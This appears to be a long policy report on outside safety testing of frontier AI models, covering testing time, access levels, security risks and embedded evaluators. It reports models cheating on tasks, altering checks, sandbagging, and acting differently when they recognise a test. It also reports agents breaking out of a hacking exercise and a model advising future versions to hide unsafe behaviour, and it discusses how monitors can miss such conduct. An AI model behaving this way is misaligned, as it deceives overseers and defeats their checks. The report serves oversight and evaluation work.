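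Three weeks was still an improvement on earlier tests. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said "increased access" and better evaluation science made the GPT-5 test more meaningful than those of past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two new methods. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

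These improvements depended on OpenAI's cooperation and access to the model's reasoning as well as on time, so readers can't tell from the GPT-5 case how much the extra weeks alone contributed.

### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days, 15% of the benchmark duration. It mainly tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. According to Anthropic's system card, the institute found no sabotage in its tests, and the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5.

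So a tester can do a good deal in three days, at least if it has its tests ready and earlier models for comparison. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model too. But it listed many limitations. It had tried a limited number of sabotage scenarios and had not tested other routes to harm. The model might also sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

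With more days, UK AISI could have written more scenarios and run them more often, which would have helped with some of these problems. But a model that misbehaves only when it has strong evidence that nobody is watching might pass a long test too.

#### Why Apollo gave no assessment

Apollo Research received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left eight weekdays before the release, and according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that to test.

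Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour in its preliminary tests. However, the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave outside tests. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint summary that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

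UK AISI's results seem to conflict with this, because Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of its interactions with the institute. The two organisations used different scenarios, which may explain the difference. When UK AISI showed the model a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5. The low rate of remarks therefore did not mean that the model was usually unaware of being tested.

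Apollo's decision is the clearest case of a lack of time affecting what the public learned. Other testers might have published the reassuring preliminary result with a caveat, and many readers would have forgotten the caveat.

Neither test proves that Anthropic broke the EU Code. The Code calls 20 business days appropriate for "most" risks and methods, so it allows exceptions. A developer could also argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was a modest update to a model that outsiders had already tested, though that argument is weaker when a tester has found that its existing methods no longer work.

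### What testers do with more time

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they rely on existing tools and usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A short test is therefore better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but if they had found nothing in that time, it would have been very weak evidence that no such jailbreak existed.

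#### Building new tests

Some tests take longer to build than any access window lasts. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its simulated company network, so it could not have waited for a developer to send a model before starting. Testers have to build tests like this between releases and use the window to run them.

Apollo had a different problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It needed experiments that took account of how this particular model behaved, and it could not have known what to build until it had seen the model. A longer window makes this kind of work possible.

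#### Elicitation

With more time, testers can try more ways of getting a model to do its best. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compared its usual agent software with OpenAI's Codex and another simple program. The alternatives seemed to perform worse, but METR could not run all of them on exactly the same tasks. It thought a better setup was unlikely to change its conclusions, though a complete comparison would have given it more evidence for this.

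#### Reading transcripts

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows how much careful reading can change a result. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. METR's staff read the flagged runs and decided the model had cheated in 14. When they counted those runs as failures, the estimated 50% time horizon fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

Staff also read many failed runs and found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The two checks moved the estimate in opposite directions, so a tester who skips them cannot assume the error will be on the cautious side. Both changes were small compared with the uncertainty range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR concluded that neither affected its risk assessment.

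#### Repeating runs

Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model deceives its user in an average of one in 100 runs, and each run is independent, a tester who does 100 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no deception. With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%.

Extra days matter most when the developer limits how much a tester can use the model, because under a daily cap, a tester with twice as many days can do twice as many runs. Google gave outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro higher limits than ordinary customers but still capped their use, for example by requests per minute or tokens per day.

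Unless their runs are tightly capped, testers can do thousands quickly, but interpreting the results takes longer. Apollo, for example, ran one scenario 10,000 times in its three days with GPT-6 Astra but could not determine what the low rate of misbehaviour meant.

### How well do developers' reasons hold up?

#### Competition

A developer that waits for testers may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer tests can delay a release and take time from the developer's staff, who have to oversee them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 73 days later. Four weeks of outside testing would have taken more than a third of that time.

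Competition explains why testing windows are short, but it does not make the results of a short test more reliable. A longer test also doesn't have to delay the release by its full length, since outsiders can work while the developer's staff run their own tests and prepare safeguards. Competition is a better argument for setting a minimum period for every developer than for letting each one choose its own.

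#### Earlier checkpoints

Testers can also start before the final version exists. OpenAI gave its outside red-teamers snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch. Early access is the most useful of the developers' answers because testers can find faults in their own methods early. METR, for example, found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs from an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

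The same evaluation also shows the limits of this approach. METR's log for November 2025 reads as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early checkpoint. |
| 5 November | It gets access to the model's reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions. |
| 7 November | It receives a second checkpoint. |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most important questions. |
| 11 November | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one. |
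| 12 November | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a draft report. |

METR called this two weeks of evaluation. But except where it refers to an early checkpoint, the report uses results that METR collected after the warning on 12 November, two days before it sent the draft. The earlier work was still useful, but METR produced most of the published results in much less than two weeks.

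How much a model changes between checkpoints also varies. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had begun to underperform deliberately, Anthropic compared successive snapshots on about 200 tasks from its dangerous-capability tests. It found eight on which a later snapshot did clearly worse, but it looked only for declines. Increases in ability, such as the one UK AISI found between two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, matter more for safety.

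Early access therefore resolves much of the complaint if testers also have enough time to repeat their most important tests on the version the developer will release.

#### Continuing relationships

A tester that already knows a developer's models can spread its work over several releases instead of starting over with each one. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5, which it had tested more thoroughly. It then estimated how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months if progress followed past trends, and found the risk low even on aggressive assumptions. But METR acknowledged that an unexpected breakthrough could make the forecast wrong, and it relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not independently verified.

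Testers who have a relationship with a developer can also lose access when they need it. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received access to its systems at several stages of development. A year later, it gave UK AISI no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions in its hacking tests, 17 of them by the previous model, Claude Mythos 5, but its experience with that model could not replace testing the new one.

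Governments can also interrupt access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the White House interrupted Britain's access until October. Even a few days' delay can be a serious loss when testers have only a week or two.

#### Testing after release

Developers can continue testing after a release and correct problems as they find them. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6 during its limited preview, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI later called the time before general availability its "most extensive evaluation period yet".

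A limited preview is a reasonable compromise, since few people can misuse the model while tests continue. But testers appear to have had longer before release if the developer counts to the general release instead of the preview. Testing after general release is a weaker safeguard because people may already have used the model to cause harm. The developer can still improve its filters, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

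OpenAI also reported using more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This is a large effort, but the figure doesn't show how long the search lasted. Running at once, 10,000 of the processors that OpenAI used as its unit would complete 700,000 hours of work in less than three days. OpenAI also ran this search itself, so it doesn't address a complaint about the time outsiders had.

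### What a timeline should contain

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is close to what readers need. It identifies each checkpoint, records when OpenAI chose the final one and discloses the bug that made METR repeat its tests. It does not show how many people worked on the evaluation or when OpenAI decided to release the model. A complete timeline would give:

- the date on which the tester received each checkpoint, and which one the developer released
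- the date on which access ended, and any days lost to faults or unanswered questions
- the number of days spent testing, and the approximate staff time
- the date on which the developer received the results, and the date on which it decided to release the model
- the dates of any limited preview and of general release
- the tests that the tester shortened or dropped because it ran out of time.

The date of the release decision matters because results that arrive afterwards cannot have influenced it. For Larkfield, two sentences would give most of the other details: "Three people at Tarn tested the 2 March checkpoint for ten working days and reported on 3 April. They had no time to test the checkpoint we released on 14 April."

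Developers have little reason to keep these dates secret once a model is public, since they reveal almost nothing about how the model works. METR was under a non-disclosure agreement when it published its log, and OpenAI had to approve the report.

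## What do testers need to see?

Extra weeks are of limited use to testers who can only type questions into a chat window. Testers need at least a version of the model without its safeguards to measure dangerous skills such as hacking. They probably need to look inside the model to find out whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. But giving outsiders deeper access also exposes more that could be stolen or leaked.

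### Six kinds of access

Suppose the government institute in the Larkfield example gives L-5 the same 20 hacking exercises at every depth of access. The results are invented.

| Access | New question the tester can answer | Result for L-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | What can an ordinary customer get the model to do? | Refuses 12 exercises and solves 3 |
| A version with safeguards removed | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? | Refuses none and solves 9 |
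| Written reasoning | Why did the model fail? | In 4 of the 11 failures, the reasoning contains the right solution but the answer is wrong |
| Fine-tuning | What could the model do after further training? | Solves 14 |
| Weights and activations | Is there something in the model that its text does not show? | Internal signals associated with tests appear in 15 exercises |
| Company records | Is there another explanation for the results? | The training data included 3 of the exercises with their solutions |

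A tester with only the public version would have reported three solved exercises, and one with everything except the records would have reported 14. If L-5 solved three of those 14 from memory, it solved 11 of the 17 that were new to it. Deeper access can therefore correct estimates that are too high as well as too low.

*Safeguards.* A request can go unanswered because the developer trained the model to refuse it, or because a separate filter blocks the request or the answer. Testers who can switch the filters off can tell which happened.

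Testers need to see a model's reasoning because it often helps them decide whether the model failed by accident or was "sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose. For example, four of L-5's failures look suspicious because the model had already found the solution, but they might have been careless mistakes. However, a model can leave things out of its reasoning.

*Fine-tuning.* Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts users might type. Charnock and colleagues point out that this makes queries an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Testing with fine-tuning matters most for models that customers can download or fine-tune themselves.

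*Weights and activations.* A model's weights are the numbers set in training. When the model processes a text, it uses them to compute temporary numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The last step gives a probability for each possible next token. Even these probabilities can save a tester a lot of work. Suppose L-5 has to answer a question with "yes" or "no", and there is a 0.1% chance that it will give a false "no". A tester who sees the probabilities can find this out in one run, while a tester who sees only answers needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the false "no" at least once.

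*Company records* include descriptions of the training data, the settings of the finished product, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says that an outsider needs the exact prompts and scoring rules to repeat a developer's test, but that some methods would reveal trade secrets or depend on systems that a company cannot share securely. Developers sometimes offer an assurance instead. For GPT-5, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not check this assurance as it could have checked full test reports.

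The forum also acknowledges that documents describe how the company meant a system to work, and practice may differ. An investigator who has records but no access to the model may be unable to tell whether it does. METR was in roughly that position in August 2026, when three of its researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They could not query the main model involved.

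### Three access levels and the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say exactly what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access and matched each to a standard mentioned in the Code. Each level in this table includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
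|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries to several checkpoints, with and without safeguards; written reasoning | Product instructions, an outline of the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, the responses of safety filters | Settings for tools, detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
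| AL3, "white-box" | Activations, full access to filters, more flexible fine-tuning | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities. AL3 might suit a model that is a step change, if the decision to release it depends on the results.

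Many testers have had less access than even AL1 provides. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is too short to meet AL1. METR had much of the model access in AL1 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not say for how long.

#### Which level is "appropriate"?

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code, but warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art. If the matching in the table is right, AL2 should be the normal level for a new frontier model and AL1 the exception.

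An evaluator could even argue for AL3. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's examples of adequate access for outsiders, which include activations as well as written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. But these are only examples, so a developer could argue that its model or the planned test does not require them. Both sides can cite the Code until the AI Office gives guidance.

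AL2 seems a reasonable demand, because developers have already provided most of its parts at different times. For example, OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes details of how their safeguards work. There was much less precedent for AL3. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they relied on public information.

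### How much does deeper access help?

The three levels are based on the assumption that a tester who sees more will reach better conclusions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (November 2026) tested how far this is true in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*. They measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, compared with more queries or computing power, and whether one of these can make up for a lack of another.

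They used small neural networks, called probes, in place of human auditors. A probe receives only what an auditor would see at a certain level of access and learns to answer one question about the model. The researchers already knew the correct answers, so they could score each probe. They then varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe across three tasks:

- **Fairness:** estimating how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people.
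- **Manipulation:** detecting when a developer reports the model's response to a different input instead of its real response.
- **Lies:** deciding whether a language model's reply is a lie.

Deeper access mattered least for fairness. With a reasonably large probe, it cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense, because an auditor who collects enough of the model's answers can see the difference between two groups in them.

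For manipulation, by contrast, probes given only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. The false responses were plausible on their own, so the probes needed internal information to detect the mismatch with the input.

#### The lie detector in numbers

The researchers tested how well probes detect lies in four language models that anyone can download, with up to 72 billion parameters. They scored each probe by how often it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.50, and a perfect probe scores 1.

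| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The 0.73 follows from the gain of about 0.17 that the researchers reported for the extra transcripts. In 100 pairs of a lie and an honest reply, a probe with few transcripts and no internal access would get about 27 pairs the wrong way round. Thirty times as many transcripts would reduce that to ten. Access to one layer would reduce it to eight without extra transcripts, and to two with them.

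So a developer that refuses internal access could make up for much of the auditor's loss by allowing more queries, but on average not all of it. The layer closest to the model's output was the useful one, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so the auditor did not need to see everything. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model was told to deceive. With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on such lies but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely claiming not to know an answer. For one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra data often made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had adapted too closely to the original kind.

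This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because nobody can give an auditor labelled examples of an unnoticed deception. Goyal and colleagues also caution that three tasks cannot represent every audit. Their results are good evidence against a single access rule for all tests, but weaker evidence about how much access a test of a frontier model would need.

### When a model recognises the test

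Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently as a result. Signs of it were one reason Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and drew no firm conclusion from its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside testers cannot solve this problem with queries alone. A model that can deceive and recognise tests might behave well until its release. Testers who can read its reasoning will notice if it writes that it may be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written remarks.

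Finding awareness still does not show that it affects behaviour. For that, a tester has to change the awareness and see what happens. Apollo did this with OpenAI's o3 in a joint project with the company:

| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove remarks about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert such remarks | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing the remarks would raise the number of covert actions in 1,000 runs from 132 to about 242. A tester who counted only the unedited runs would have underestimated the problem by almost half. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning while it worked, which ordinary query access does not allow. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with tests in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

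Deleting sentences from a model's reasoning may disrupt it in ways unrelated to tests, which could explain part of the o3 result. However, the opposite edit had the opposite effect, which makes it more likely that awareness itself mattered.

#### What Apollo wants developers to provide

Apollo asks that outside evaluators get, at a minimum, access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can reduce a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo says outsiders should be able to use an equivalent method. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access that the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it.

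Apollo has an interest in this argument because it would receive the access. Still, it has a strong case that outsiders need tools similar to Anthropic's to check results such as the company's Mythos Preview figures and its findings from suppressing internal signals. Apollo is less convincing on how much outsiders would learn. It expects activations to be harder to disguise than text, but Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors had access to activations and still failed on unfamiliar lies.

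Parity is probably the most practical of the proposals, because the developer has already built the tools and nobody has to decide in advance which level every model requires. But a developer that never examined the inside of its model would have no obligation to outsiders under this rule, so parity would also need a minimum level.

### The security risks of deeper access

Developers have good reasons to worry about what outsiders might take or lose, because they cannot get a model back once it has spread online. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

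Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert set out such risks in a matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. The study drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. It covers only non-governmental evaluators of closed models, so it does not apply directly to AISI or CAISI.

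The matrix compares types of access with risks. This is a selection:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |

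A "High" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this type of access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings are provisional expert judgements, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

Refusing internal access doesn't remove the risk of theft, because someone who can only query a model could still collect many of its answers and train a copy on them. For each type of risk, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and say whether the developer or both sides should be responsible for them.

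#### One cell of the matrix

Reading a model's internals has a "high" rating for theft, mainly because a tester with the weights could copy them. Suppose Tarn Evaluations wants to examine L-5's activations for signs that the model recognises a test. Larkfield could apply the study's proposals as follows:

1. Larkfield keeps the weights in a secure enclave, an isolated part of its own computers. Tarn sends in its analysis program and never receives the model.
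2. The enclave is a "no-export" environment, so Tarn can take out only approved results, such as a score for each run.
3. Larkfield screens Tarn's staff, logs their sessions and closes their accounts automatically on 3 April.
4. The contract protects Larkfield's intellectual property and requires Tarn to destroy any leftover data.

The second step provides most of the protection against theft of the weights. Suppose L-5's weights take up one terabyte and Larkfield lets Tarn export ten megabytes of results a day. Over the 26-day access window, a dishonest employee could take out 260 megabytes, or 0.026% of the weights. Copying all of them at that rate would take about 274 years. The limit would still let Tarn export thousands of scores.

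The study does not re-rate cells with the safeguards in place, so whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement. The risk of someone stealing the full weights looks small. Other secrets take up much less space, and a description of L-5's design would fit easily within one day's limit, so someone has to check what the results contain as well as their size.

These checks could also expose the tester's methods to the developer. If Larkfield can read Tarn's program and logs, it can learn what Tarn looks for and prepare its next model accordingly. Google DeepMind's trial in August 2026 addressed this problem by letting outsiders keep their questions hidden. Charnock and colleagues note that the technology still needs to become more efficient for very large computations, and that the developer's staff need time to set it up.

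#### How dangerous is fine-tuning?

The two studies seem to disagree about fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they consider "clearly within reach" and unlikely to create significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall.

The danger depends partly on which copy of the model the tester changes. If an attacker tampers with the version that customers use, every later user is affected. If Tarn fine-tunes a separate copy on Larkfield's servers, and Larkfield deletes it afterwards, customers never encounter the altered model. Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of isolated fine-tuning, so the studies differ less in practice than in their ratings. Some danger would remain after the copy was deleted, because Tarn's staff would still know which training examples had removed L-5's safeguards,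 and a criminal with fine-tuning access could use the same examples.

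## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems, records and staff. They can follow a model while the company trains it and uses it internally, and they can see how staff respond when something goes wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let such evaluators in. METR's team at Anthropic has had nearly the same access as an employee since October. OpenAI's agreements with four organisations are narrower, and critics say they fall short of what its chief executive promised.

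### Dangers that arise before release

Developers use new models internally before customers get them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research paper, examines how this internal use could lead to a loss of control, particularly if a company lets a model automate its AI research. Outsiders who test only the version meant for customers would learn little about such use.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking exercise and attacked Hugging Face, which showed that the danger is real. An outside test in the weeks before a release would not have prevented this, because the damage happened during OpenAI's own testing. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

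Problems can also start in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, including cheating that nobody noticed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

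The final checkpoint may not reveal such a problem. Suppose Larkfield trains L-5 on 50,000 programming tasks and scores its work with automatic checks. In 400 of the tasks, L-5 alters the checks to get full marks, and it usually says so in its written reasoning. Larkfield's engineers then penalise any reasoning that mentions altering the checks, and the mentions stop. L-5 may have stopped cheating, or it may still be cheating without mentioning it.

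Tarn Evaluations, which sees only a late checkpoint, would find innocent-looking reasoning in both cases. An embedded evaluator could inspect the checks themselves in the next 50,000 tasks. If L-5 altered them in 380, the penalty mostly taught it to keep quiet about doing so. The engineers' decision would then be partly at fault, which no test of the model alone would reveal.

Apollo Research calls this kind of work a training-run assessment. The evaluator studies intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming, and that outsiders should either carry out these assessments or verify the developer's safety claims. Apollo would benefit if developers agreed, because it intends to do such assessments itself. But its experience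 supports the argument, since evaluation awareness has already made its results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret.

### How an evaluator can test a safety claim

In Apollo's method, the developer makes specific claims about safety and the evaluator tries to verify or refute them. Apollo will use this method at OpenAI to examine "subversion", where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening the controls on its successors. The table lists the four claims, each with an invented example of evidence against it.

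| Claim | Example of evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion. | The model got high rewards for attempts in which it had disabled a monitor. |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion. | In a new test scenario, the model secretly sabotages a safety experiment. |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. | A log shows an agent deleting the record of its own actions. |
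| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. | The model carries out a sabotage task while its reasoning looks innocent. |

Specific claims are useful because an evaluator can prove them wrong. An evaluator could disprove the claim about internal use with a single log, but would find it almost impossible to disprove a statement that OpenAI "takes subversion seriously."

Confirming that claim is much harder, and depends on whether the company would have noticed an attempt. Suppose a model made three attempts at subversion, and OpenAI's monitors had the same independent chance of catching each one. They would miss all three 0.1% of the time if that chance was 90%, and 73% of the time if it was 10%. A record of no detected attempts is therefore weak evidence until Apollo has tested the claim that attempts would be detected.

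The method's main weakness is that it covers only the claims on the list. None of OpenAI's four claims concerns model theft, help with biological weapons, or whether managers follow the company's release policy. An evaluator who can search the company's records more freely may find a problem that nobody thought to make a claim about.

### What the companies promised in September

Dario Amodei promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would embed evaluators in the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. Critics have since used that phrase to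 criticize OpenAI.

The White House accord of late September contains a weaker promise. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pledged that their companies would work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices, as NPR reported. The pledge does not require the outsider to work inside the company or see what an employee sees. A developer could arguably comply by hiring one firm to review its documents. But the accord covers six companies, and only two had made the stronger promise.

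#### Anthropic chose Faculty first, then METR

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The planned work includes testing models, attacking their safeguards and checking whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

The choice of Accenture fitted poorly with Anthropic's own criteria. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it is a business partner, and Anthropic pays for its testing.

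In the same update, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

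Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic described its other partnerships as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So although Faculty was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, it was not the first to get the access Amodei had promised.

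SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards, so evaluators may be able to move to a higher level.

Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports the idea that an outsider who stays can learn more than one who visits. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

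### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each organisation's access depends on its task.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limit on its work |
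|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | OpenAI must agree to the claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | The first assessment covers one run; the scope of the other was still under discussion |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training are good enough | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
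| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

#### The Apollo pilot

A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine the four claims in two stages. Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. It did not give a start date when it announced the pilot.

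OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning results, including the rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints. Tarn would need these materials to find out whether L-5 had stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. But Apollo can examine only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to, so it may be unable to follow evidence of a problem back to an earlier model.

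OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may find this promise hard to enforce, since a document can both embarrass the company and contain a trade secret.

Apollo can speak with employees OpenAI has selected and can suggest others. If someone not on the list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager would therefore have no confidential way to discuss it with Apollo.

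OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, before publication, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo keeps the right to publish a statement listing the questions it could not assess and explaining how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the logs and report any it finds, subject to redaction. If the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the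 engineer said.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers can be mistaken and publishing a rumour could be unfair to the company. It also means that, for the most serious things staff say, the public may see only a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The right to publish that note is valuable, and METR had much weaker protection under its informal understanding with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol.

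#### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR has more freedom to choose what to investigate. In its alignment assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, METR looks for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can query relevant checkpoints, read the model's attempts at training tasks, and see records of misbehaviour that monitors flagged.

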